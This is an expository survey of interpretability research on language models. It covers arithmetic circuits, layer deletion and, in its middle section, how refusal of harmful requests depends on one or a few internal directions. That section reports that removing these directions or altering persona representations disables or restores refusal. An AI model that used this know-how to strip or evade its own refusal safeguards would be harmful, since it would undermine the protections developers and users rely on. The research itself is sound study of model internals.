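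Whether this counts as one algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. The clock and pizza algorithms combine their inputs differently and have different weaknesses, so predicting a network's errors still requires knowing which one it uses. The abstract description also nearly fits the bag of heuristics. For 226 − 68, a neuron for results between 150 and 180 and one for results ending in 8 leave only 158, 168 and 178, and a third rule could eliminate the last two. But the small networks generate all their tests from one formula, whereas Llama's rules also include some for digit patterns and identical numbers.

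### Evidence that could decide the matter for language models

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) finds no consensus on whether ordinary language models reason abstractly or rely on memorisation and heuristics, and says a mixture of the two is likely.

Part of the disagreement may be about how to describe the same neurons. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave with a period of 10 that peaks at 1 for sums ending in 8 and is 0.81 for sums ending in 7 or 9. If the neuron is active only when the wave is above 0.9, a plot of its activity will look exactly like the rule "the result ends in 8". Removing the neuron will mostly reduce accuracy on sums ending in 8, as the heuristics account predicts, even though the wave comes from a general representation.

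Removing a whole frequency would be more informative. In a pure clock, every right answer would lose the same amount, regardless of the two numbers. With separate rules, the loss should vary from sum to sum. In a pizza, it should vary only with the difference between the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark removed the entire helix at once, which did about as much damage as removing the whole vector. This confirms that the model needs the helix but doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

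A general procedure should work however someone phrases the problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested three Llama 3 models on equations, word problems and Python code. The same small set of neurons was important in all three formats and mostly followed the same kinds of rule in each. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

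The heuristics therefore work for sums written in more than one format, which makes the bag of heuristics more like a reusable calculator. The high success rate is less surprising given that these neurons are in the layers that produce the answer, so copying their activations largely copies the answer. The experiment shows that the formats share a final stage, but it doesn't show why the model failed in one of them.

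*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives stronger evidence for a shared procedure. When asked which month comes six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B seems to add 8 and 6 in ordinary base 10 and then convert 14 to February, rather than add directly on a circle of 12. It does the same for hours and days, using a set of only 28 neurons that write waves of particular periods. The study covers one model and three kinds of cycle, but rules specific to each subject can't easily explain this reuse.

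Rules for particular ranges and digit patterns should fail on numbers outside those ranges, while a digit-by-digit procedure should still work. The models above have single tokens only for fairly small numbers, so most of the evidence comes from sums that don't need such a procedure. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* argues that the known circuits for addition may not capture what models really do, because they have no carrying step. This objection is not decisive for small numbers, since the two routes that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for 36 + 59 work without one.

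Longer numbers take up several tokens, so the model does need some equivalent of carrying to add them. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studies sums of several numbers and finds that a model's internal states for the same digit fall into separate groups, depending on the carry from the previous column. The states therefore contain information about the carry, but a readout alone can't establish that the model uses it.

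A model's mistakes on long sums are also evidence of how it adds. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Most of their errors (88%, 63% and 92%, respectively) came from either misaligning the two numbers or carrying wrongly in a column where the digits added up to 9 or 10.

The carrying errors mostly fitted a simple statistical model in which each borderline column has the same chance $p$ of going wrong, so a sum with $n$ such columns avoids them with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 2%, this probability is 82% for 10 columns and 49% for 35. An unreliable step that the language model repeats for every column would produce this pattern. A set of unrelated rules could also produce it, but only if the rules were about equally reliable.

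*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) derives a formula for how accuracy should fall as inputs get longer if a model uses the same method at every length. On ordinary addition, the accuracy of Gemini Flash and DeepSeek fit the formula, but Gemini Pro's did not. Gemini Pro's accuracy also fit when the prompt prescribed a particular digit-by-digit method and asked for every intermediate step. The suggested explanation is that Gemini Pro normally switches between algorithms depending on the length of the numbers. If so, it would use a single procedure for each sum, but not the same one for all sums.

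## Refusal and other behaviours that depend on a single direction

In many chat models, refusal of harmful requests depends largely on a single direction in the residual stream, even though the requests cover a wide range of subjects. This looks like the opposite of how Llama 3 8B subtracts two numbers. It uses thousands of neurons for subtraction, and removing the neurons for any one rule leaves most answers unchanged.

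### What a direction is

A direction is a fixed pattern across the entries of the residual stream. If $x$ is the stream at one position and $\hat{r}$ is a list of the same length, scaled to length 1, the stream's value along the direction is

$$x \cdot \hat{r} = \sum_i x_i \hat{r}_i.$$

If the stream has two entries and $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$, the value is 3 for $(5, 0)$, 4 for $(0, 5)$ and 0 for $(4, -3)$. A direction therefore doesn't have to match any single entry or neuron. It can represent a concept if the value is high on inputs where the concept applies and low on others.

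A direction in a model's activations mediates a behaviour if the prompt influences the behaviour through the activations' component along that direction. A correlation between the component and the behaviour is not enough to show this. Removing the component must stop the behaviour on the same prompt, and adding it must produce the behaviour on a prompt that gives no reason for it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found both effects for the refusal of harmful requests across a range of open chat models.

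This seems to count against redundancy as a general feature of language models. If a model had four independent routes from a harmful request to a refusal, each enough on its own, it would still refuse after losing one, much as GPT-2 small still names the right person without its three name movers.

But a direction is not a component. Because the stream is a sum, its value along $\hat{r}$ is also a sum,

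$$x \cdot \hat{r} = \sum_c o_c \cdot \hat{r},$$

where $o_c$ is what component $c$ has written (counting the token's own vector as a component). Losing the direction silences everything that any component writes along it, backups included. GPT-2 small would fail the same test on the name task. Its preference for "Mary" over "John" depends on the final stream's value along one direction, fixed by the unembedding matrix, and without that value it couldn't tell the names apart however many heads supported the answer.

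Every choice between two next tokens depends on a single direction at the very end of the model, so a single-direction result is more informative if the direction acts well before the output, as it seems to for refusal. Even then, the result doesn't show how many pathways feed that direction. In the toy system, for example, five detectors feed one mediator.

### Many writers, one signal

Circuit tracing shows many routes leading into refusal. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to write an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia because the two together give off a toxic gas. Lindsey and colleagues studied this refusal, then looked at the connections between features across prompts in general. They found that many features for particular harms feed more general "harmful request" features, which in turn activate features for refusing. On 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features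 were consistently influential. These fell into loose groups, which Lindsey and colleagues took to suggest that the mechanism is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Lee and others also traced features that activate the refusal direction.

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, measured which parts of a model write along the refusal direction. They studied Gemma 2 2B, Phi-4-Mini, Qwen3-4B and Mistral Small 3.2, treating each attention layer and each MLP layer as one component. In each model they found a group of 10 to 13 components that refusal depends on, out of the 27 to 39 that come before the direction takes effect. Silencing what these groups write along the direction reproduced 88% to 101% of the effect of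 removing the direction altogether.

Attention layers made the largest individual contributions, while MLP layers made smaller, more spread-out ones. In Qwen3-4B, two MLP layers in the group pushed against refusal on average. Silencing them made the intervention about 10 percentage points less effective, although it should have strengthened refusal if nothing else changed. Presumably, other components change their outputs in response.

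Siu and colleagues conclude that most of the components are redundant for refusal, in the sense that an experimenter doesn't need to intervene on them. But they are poor backups for the main group, because if they could produce a refusal by themselves, silencing that group would have had little effect on refusal.

The reverse experiment silenced only the components outside the main group. Gemma and Phi then answered 1.6% and 3.3% of harmful requests, but Mistral answered 17.8% and Qwen 34.6%. Siu and colleagues interpret the higher figures as a sign that these two models encode refusal more redundantly. If redundancy means that losing a part has little effect, the figures seem to suggest the opposite, because the intact main group couldn't sustain refusal alone on some requests. In Qwen, at least, the refusal signal seems to come from many parts, with little spare capacity.

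Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a similar spread across individual attention heads in OLMo-3-7B. The strongest head supplied 11.7% of the heads' measured contribution to the refusal decision, the ten strongest supplied 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLP layers supplied 38% of what the model writes at the position where it decides whether to refuse.

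### Recognising harm and declining to help

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that models represent "this is harmful" and "I should refuse" along different directions. The study used harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At the end of the user's request, the model's internal states grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the last position before the reply, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the directions for harm and refusal had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so they were almost at right angles.

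Zhao and colleagues then asked models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only the answers "Certainly" and "No". Strengthening the harm signal tended to change the answer for a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal generally left it at "No". They also found that further training that made a model accept harmful requests barely changed its internal judgement of harm.

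The evidence for the harm direction is stronger in some models than in others. In a similar test, Reblitz-Richardson found that this direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was initially 23% but fell to zero in a comparison that controlled for the size of the change.

A reader of the researchers' online summary raised a different objection, that answering "No" to a question about harm is not a refusal, since a model that refused would decline to answer the question. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting the words models learn to use when they refuse.

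*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives this some support. It compares cases where a small model declines to answer a question with cases where it answers wrongly. Many features make up the refusal direction, but only one has the causal effect, which it produces by writing the refusal's opening token. A search through the same 32,768 features found no such feature for wrong answers, and the features most strongly linked to those concern topic, phrasing and format. If refusal of harmful requests in larger models also works like this, part of the bottleneck is unsurprising, because models can have many reasons to refuse and still begin almost every refusal with the same word.

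What feeds the decision varies between models. Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs of matched requests that lead OLMo-3 to opposite moral judgements. The experiment swaps part of the internal state between the two requests in a pair and records how far refusal and moral judgement shift. The table gives the shift as a share of the full effect when the swap covers only some of the directions that represent moral content:

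| Directions swapped | Moral judgement | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

OLMo-3's moral judgement responds to more and more of the moral content, but its refusal levels off after three directions, at about the level a single harm direction can produce. OLMo-3 therefore seems to refuse based on a fairly narrow cue. However, the difference between moral judgement and refusal is not statistically reliable with so few pairs. There was also little refusal to study, since OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of even the most severe requests in one test.

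In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refusal responded to moral content about as broadly as judgement did, with shares of 0.85 and 0.79. Removing refusal also lowered the accuracy of Llama's moral judgements from 75% to 60%, but hardly changed OLMo-3's. The last step can be narrow in both models even though a wider range of information reaches it in Llama.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that a model can compute the refusal signal and still not act on it, depending on a later representation of the character it is playing. The refusal and persona directions overlap only slightly, so the persona does not simply cancel the refusal signal. When Zhong and Li neutralised the persona's influence in the late layers, refusal returned to about its usual rate in both models tested. Neutralising a random direction did not have this effect.

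Unlike redundant pathways, control points in series make a behaviour less reliable, because the behaviour fails if any one of them fails. If three stages each work on 95% of requests and fail independently, the whole chain works on about 86%.

Refusal also competes with tendencies to comply. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Haiku started to answer a disguised harmful request before identifying what the request was. After it did, features for refusing competed with a tendency to finish the explanation, and the model refused only later in the reply. Some refusal features also promoted a direct refusal and suppressed the softer opening "However", which other refusal features promoted. A refusal can therefore depend on the balance between several active pathways even if most of its support passes through one signal.

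### More than one direction

Later studies found several directions that affect refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, describe them as a cone, meaning every direction of the form

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where the $b_i$ are $N$ directions at right angles to each other and at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero. They found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones of more dimensions, possibly because their residual streams have more room for separate directions.

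Two directions at right angles can still depend on each other, since a later layer can read from one and write along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction also weakened a second, perpendicular direction in later layers. They therefore used a stricter test, under which two directions are independent only if removing either one leaves the other equally strong throughout the network. Several directions approximately met this test and still affected refusal much more than random directions did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together had a larger effect, with diminishing returns after the fourth.

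Several directions don't necessarily make refusal redundant. Suppose each of four directions adds 1 to a total, and the model refuses if the total is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, any one direction is enough and the other three are spare. If it is 3.5, losing any one direction stops the refusal. The results for Gemma fall between these extremes, because losing one direction stops some refusals and losing others as well stops more. This would happen if requests differ in how far they exceed the threshold. Such a system resembles the toy vote system, in which no part switches on to replace another.

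Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they selected all their directions for the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. A direction can also affect refusal in an experiment without affecting it in ordinary use. As a check, they showed that specially constructed inputs can weaken the model's activity along one of the independent directions, so this activity at least responds to text.

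Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including responses to harmful requests, to questions with missing information and to tasks that the model can't perform. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for these had typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet in all three models tested, strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

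The directions mainly changed how the model refused. One associated with requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, while others produced legal warnings or brief expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues traced the pattern to a small core of features shared by the different kinds of refusal, along with many specialised ones. The core doesn't explain every refusal, since models without the direction for safety refusals still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that the directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests overlap only partly.

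There may also be real backups before the shared step. According to Joad and colleagues, Prakash and others found in 2026 that some refusal features, which they called "hydra" features, stay dormant until earlier features are suppressed. These resemble the backup heads in GPT-2 small more closely than anything in the work on directions does, which suggests that refusal can have backups at one stage and a bottleneck at another.

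*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) makes a broader claim of redundancy, that many different sets of neurons can produce refusal. It compares two methods of choosing neurons in four models. Only 3% to 6% of the neurons chosen by either method were chosen by both, but changing either set was enough to make a model refuse.

Inducing a behaviour is weaker evidence of redundancy than failing to remove one. Thousands of neurons can write along any given direction, so two almost separate sets of neurons could both trigger the behaviour through the same direction, even if the unmodified model uses only one set or neither.

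### Sentiment, a partial comparison

Refusal, sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative) and true/false verdicts all depend heavily on a small part of a model's activity. In the models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, one or two neurons supply slightly more than half of the preference for the right true/false verdict.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that a single direction captures most of the distinction between positive and negative text across a range of models and tasks. When they removed this direction while a model classified sentences from film reviews, the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. For example, an accuracy of 90% on a task where guessing gives 50% would fall to about 60%.

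That leaves roughly a quarter of the above-chance performance, so the model has some other information about sentiment or represents part of it differently. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that a single direction may not fully capture sentiment, because the direction researchers find for a concept can vary with their data.

Sentiment is spread across positions in the text more than across directions. Tigges and colleagues found that models summarise it at commas and names, which have no sentiment of their own. Removing the direction at commas alone reduced above-chance accuracy by 36%, almost half of the loss from removing it everywhere. Later parts of the model could still have read the sentiment directly from the emotional words, but evidently they didn't do so well enough to replace the summaries. A summary can therefore become a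 bottleneck even when the information in it is available elsewhere.

### Why fine-tuning might produce a narrow control point

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of varied text. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples to behave as an assistant, including by refusing harmful requests. The two stages may favour different mechanisms, though this is largely conjecture.

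Pretraining rewards a model for learning any cue that improves its predictions, even one that overlaps with cues it already uses, so many partly redundant routes could build up. Fine-tuning for refusal instead trains the model to respond in much the same way to requests about weapons, fraud and harassment. The model can already recognise these subjects, so the smallest sufficient change may be to connect that knowledge to one new signal. Once that signal produces the refusals that developers want, further training puts little pressure on the model to develop a second.

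Lindsey and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches the model about separate kinds of harm and fine-tuning connects them. The features they found for specific harms respond mostly to text like that used in pretraining, while the general "harmful request" features typically respond to conversations with an assistant. When they trained feature dictionaries on pretraining data alone, they found very few features for refusal. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that harm directions vary between categories of risk while refusal directions are more uniform, and conjecture that fine-tuning often acts on the shared, superficial part.

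Reblitz-Richardson tested the idea on OLMo-3, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. The refusal direction in the finished chat model had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with its nearest counterpart before fine-tuning. This is about twice what unrelated directions with similar statistics would reach, so a weak precursor existed before fine-tuning. The precursor came no closer to the final direction during the last part of pretraining. The directions for moral content, by contrast, had settled by the end of pretraining, and fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees without rebuilding them.

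*Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory report, reports broadly similar results. Directions for different kinds of harm never merged into one during training. Directions taken from late in pretraining had only modest effects on the finished chat model, while directions from any later stage had much stronger effects.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning created most of OLMo-3's refusal mechanism, but it doesn't explain why the mechanism is low-dimensional. At the position where refusal is determined, the model's activity varies along about 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 40 at positions within the request. The same low-dimensional activity also carries the model's moral judgements. The position itself may therefore limit the dimensionality of any decision made there, regardless of fine-tuning.

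Other results show that such mechanisms can also arise without fine-tuning. Joad and colleagues cite Kissane and others (2024), who found that models without chat training also refuse a substantial number of harmful requests, and that refusal directions from chat models work in them too. On this account, fine-tuning strengthens something that already exists. Pretraining alone can also produce compact representations, such as OLMo-3's representation of moral content, which occupies about three dimensions.

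A more direct test would be to fine-tune copies of one model to refuse for different reasons and in different words, then compare how many directions each copy's refusals depend on. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open the related question of whether a refusal mechanism that responds to more of the model's knowledge would also be harder to remove.

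## Deleting and reordering whole layers: deep networks as ensembles of shallow ones

Removing a whole layer from a deep network often does little damage. One explanation is that the network behaves like an ensemble, a group of separate models whose outputs are averaged. The idea comes from image recognition. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) studied image classifiers made of blocks that each add their output to a running total, as transformer layers do.

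### Eight paths through three blocks

If $y_{i-1}$ is the total before block $i$, the block computes $f_i(y_{i-1})$ and adds it, so $y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$. Writing this out for three blocks gives

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\Big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)\Big).$$

In a network with three blocks, information can pass through $f_i$ or skip it at each block, so there are $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ paths from input to output. One skips every block, three pass through one block, three pass through two, and one passes through all three. Deleting block 2 leaves the four paths that skipped it: the direct path, the path through block 1, the path through block 3, and the path through both. A network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths, and each deletion halves the number. Without skip connections there is only one path, and deleting any layer breaks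 it.

Veit and colleagues tested this on a 110-layer network with 54 blocks, trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. Deleting a single block made no noticeable difference, except for the few that reduce the image's resolution, where it had a modest effect. Deleting any layer from a 15-layer network without skip connections reduced it to guessing. As they deleted more blocks from the residual network, its error rose smoothly, from about 6% to about 20% with ten blocks gone. The error also rose smoothly as they swapped more pairs of blocks. Ensembles similarly get worse gradually as they lose members.

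The first deletion removes half of the paths with almost no effect, so the number of paths lost is a poor measure of the damage. Veit and colleagues argue that most of the lost paths were long ones that had mattered little. They measured how much gradient, the signal that adjusts weights during training, reached the input along paths of different lengths, and found that it shrank roughly exponentially with length. Almost all of the gradient came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total.

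Short paths are also more likely to survive. If $d$ of $n$ blocks are gone, the share of paths of length $x$ that remain is $\binom{n-d}{x} / \binom{n}{x}$. For the 54-block network this gives:

| Blocks on the path | Left after 1 deletion | Left after 10 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% |

To test whether long paths were necessary, they trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at a time. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the ordinary network's 6.10%. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reports that a 14-layer network with ten functions in parallel in each block had an error of 6.42%, close to the 6.37% of a 110-layer network with as many parameters. An 8-layer version did worse, at 7.37%, so some depth was still useful.

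### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed runs of consecutive layers from language models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To choose which $n$ layers to remove, they measured how far each run turned the residual stream at the last token:

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos\left(\frac{x^{l} \cdot x^{l+n}}{|x^{l}|\,|x^{l+n}|}\right).$$

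$d$ is 0 if the direction stays the same and 0.5 if it turns by a right angle. They removed the run of layers with the smallest $d$, usually among the deeper layers, and then briefly fine-tuned the model to repair the mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap.

As more layers were removed, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, stayed close to the original and then dropped suddenly to chance. The drop came at about 45% to 55% of layers removed in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. But the loss on ordinary text rose steadily with the share removed, even after fine-tuning, so the removed layers had contributed to the models' predictions.

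*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* tests smaller changes, without retraining. Deleting one layer or swapping two neighbouring layers generally left GPT-2 and Pythia models with 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Changing the first layer was catastrophic, and so was swapping the last two in Pythia. In the middle of the network, swapping neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) also finds that running the middle layers in reverse or random order does less harm than skipping them.

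Two layers can do different things and still be swapped with little effect on the output. Suppose layer A adds 0.1 to a number and layer B adds a tenth of its input. Starting from 1, running A then B gives 1.21, and running B then A gives 1.20. Deleting either one gives 1.10. The order matters little because each layer makes such a small change that the other receives nearly the same input either way.

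*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* uses these results and others to propose that models work in four overlapping stages:

1. **Detokenization.** Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention is most local here.
2. **Feature engineering.** The next layers work out facts about the context, such as its sentiment. Reading a prediction directly from the residual stream at this point shows little progress towards the final answer.
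3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about halfway, many neurons promote particular next tokens, and the prediction moves quickly towards its final form.
4. **Residual sharpening.** In the last layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them.

There is little direct evidence for the ensemble that the third stage is named after. In one test, classifiers predicted from neuron activity whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers that used several neurons did better than those that used one, and sometimes better than the model itself. But several neurons will usually contain more information than one, even if they carry out different parts of a single computation rather than make independent predictions.

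### Recognising an answer and working one out

Gromov and colleagues found that removing any layers at all from Llama-2-70B lowered its scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. MMLU scores held up even when the model had to write out its reasoning first, so long answers alone don't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for storing knowledge.

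Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, compared the tasks more systematically. They removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then fine-tuned each pruned model on answers the original model had written. Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90% of its original performance on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, but only 63% on benchmarks where it has to write the answer. HellaSwag was one of the seven, so it resembles the reasoning tasks less than Gromov and colleagues' result suggests.

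Shrestha and colleagues found that pruned models recovered only part of their lost performance even after full fine-tuning on GSM8K math problems. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, but the unpruned model had scored 79.3%. Qwen reached 65.2% against an original 89.4%, and Mistral 11.3% against 46.1%. These experiments used modest computing resources, and the researchers don't claim that full recovery is impossible. But they found that a separate Llama model with half its layers removed still had trouble with arithmetic after retraining on about 94 billion tokens.

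Deleting single layers shows that some perform functions that others can't easily replace. Removing certain layers caused sharp drops in maths and coding, while summarisation mostly held up. Without layer 23, for example, Qwen made many more errors in matching parentheses. Because small mistakes could accumulate over a long solution, the researchers also checked only the first token of the answer on 200 sums such as "(7 + 5) − 6". Removing a layer near the middle of Llama still lowered accuracy substantially.

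The choice of measure therefore affects how redundant a layer seems. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) finds that shallow layers matter most for retrieval and for scoring answers supplied to the model, while middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning and writing. A model whose computation is damaged may still pick the right answer from four options, because that answer only has to score slightly higher than the other three.

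### Whether later layers build on earlier ones

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) directly measured how much later layers depend on earlier ones by skipping one layer at a time, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K problems, and recording how much the output of each later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers' outputs considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less and had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top.

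Yet the second-half layers mattered about as much as the earlier ones for predicting the current token. They seem to make separate adjustments to the same prediction, which is the closest language models come to an ensemble in these experiments. The first half behaves more like a sequence of dependent steps.

If models solved harder problems by adding steps, those problems should make more use of the later layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score,

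$$D = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

where $e_l$ measures how much skipping layer $l$ affects later computation. The score is the average layer number, weighted by importance. It did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. The test used only 20 examples per level.

This doesn't rule out multi-step computation, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku inferring Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, because a model could fit both steps into the range of layers it uses for every question. It also doesn't conflict with the damage to arithmetic, because a layer can be essential for every sum without doing more on the hard ones.

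Csordás and colleagues also tried to predict the internal states of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model appears to spread similar work over more layers. However, small models trained from scratch on maths used more layers for later steps of a calculation, so the transformer architecture does not prevent models from using more layers this way.

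Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found much the same in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of layers that do more than refine a prediction stayed fairly stable across model sizes and tasks, and it was no higher in versions trained to write long chains of reasoning. But the share depends on where the cutoff is set. For the 32-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, it was 73% with the cutoff where layers start to reinforce the residual stream instead of erasing from it, and 94% with the cutoff where the model's top predictions begin to resemble its final ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

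### Why late layers change so little

The placement of normalisation is a likely cause. Most current language models normalise the input to each layer but let the residual stream grow, a design called pre-norm. If every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream, the stream has length 4 after 16 layers, and the next layer turns it by about 14 degrees. After 64 layers it has length 8, and an update of the same size turns it by only about 7 degrees.

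Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that this growth makes deep layers act almost like the identity function, which passes its input on unchanged. They removed single layers from Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-7B and LLaMA2-13B and found that many layers beyond the 18th hardly affected MMLU scores. In BERT-Large, an older model that normalises after each addition (post-norm), deep layers mattered more than early ones. Because that comparison involves different tasks and training, they also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in their normalisation, and found the same contrast.

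Their remedy divides the normalised input of layer $l$ by $\sqrt{l}$, which slows the growth of the stream. It lowered the loss in models of up to 7 billion parameters. *SiameseNorm* (2026) also changes the normalisation, and deleting a layer from its model does more harm than deleting one from a pre-norm model, most clearly on arithmetic. Ordinary models may therefore tolerate deletion partly because some of their depth is wasted.

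Normalisation isn't the whole explanation. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ten designs at about 400 million parameters, narrowing the models as they added layers. Going from 16 to 32 layers raised the loss of a standard pre-norm model from 2.759 to 2.782, and Sun and colleagues' remedy did not make extra depth consistently useful either. Extra depth did help two designs that connect their layers differently. The loss fell from 2.729 to 2.699 in one that keeps several residual streams, and from 2.751 to 2.718 in one where each layer can draw directly on the outputs of all earlier layers.

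*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) finds that later layers contribute more in models that gain layers during training. Results from Llama and Qwen may also not carry over to leading models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, which use new designs for the connections between layers.

### How far the word "ensemble" fits

The paths through a residual network share nearly all their parts, unlike the members of an ordinary ensemble, which are separate models, often trained separately. The 54-block network has about 18 quadrillion paths, all built from the same 54 blocks, so a fault in one block affects half of them. The network's output also isn't strictly a sum of separate path outputs. Block 2 computes $f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))$, which is not the sum of $f_2(y_0)$ and $f_2(f_1(y_0))$ unless $f_2$ is linear. Veit and colleagues themselves say that residual networks are not strict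 ensembles. Gromov and colleagues also stress that the terms in the sum depend on each other, and they argue that networks tolerate deletion because each layer makes only a small change.

A single step-by-step procedure can tolerate deleted and reordered layers as well as an ensemble can. Suppose the right value is 1 and each of four layers closes half of the remaining gap, starting from 0. The total goes to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and then 0.9375. Deleting any one layer gives 0.875, and changing the order makes no difference. If the first layer is missing, the second writes 0.5 instead of 0.25, so the system repairs itself, as the iterative account of self-repair predicts. But these layers aren't independent members of an ensemble, because each layer's output depends on the outputs of earlier layers.

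Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, tried to distinguish averaging from this kind of smooth refinement by measuring how loss falls with depth. If $\ell$ layers make similar estimates with independent errors, the error of their average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Near its minimum, the loss depends on the square of the error, so it should fall as $1/\ell$. In small test networks trained to imitate a smooth process, the loss instead fell roughly as $1/\ell^3$ once training was complete.

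For language models, they fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla family with the formula

$$\text{loss} = L_0 + A\,w^{-a} + B\,\ell^{-b} + C\,t^{-c},$$

where $w$ is the model's width, $t$ is the amount of training data, $L_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid and the remaining letters are constants to be fitted. The exponent for depth, $b$, came out at 1.2 ± 0.3, much closer to averaging than to a fully learned smooth process. In Pythia models, updates from neighbouring layers were also only weakly related, whereas a smooth process should keep moving in a similar direction.

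This is the best quantitative evidence for averaging, but it is indirect. The smooth test networks also gave an exponent near 1 before they had finished learning, and Liu and colleagues can't rule out other mechanisms that produce the same scaling. Independence is also doubtful, because Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers in five newer model families tend to partly cancel each other's effects.

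Averaging also cannot extend across the whole network. In Pythia, the first and last layers turn the residual stream by almost a right angle, while each middle layer turns it only slightly. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that layers form groups with different functions and that averaging happens within each group. They illustrate this with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". They corrupted the landmark's name in the input to Pythia-12B, restored one internal state at a time, and found two groups of layers where restoration helped the model recover "Seattle". They interpret the earlier group as retrieving information about the Space Needle and the later one as extracting the city.

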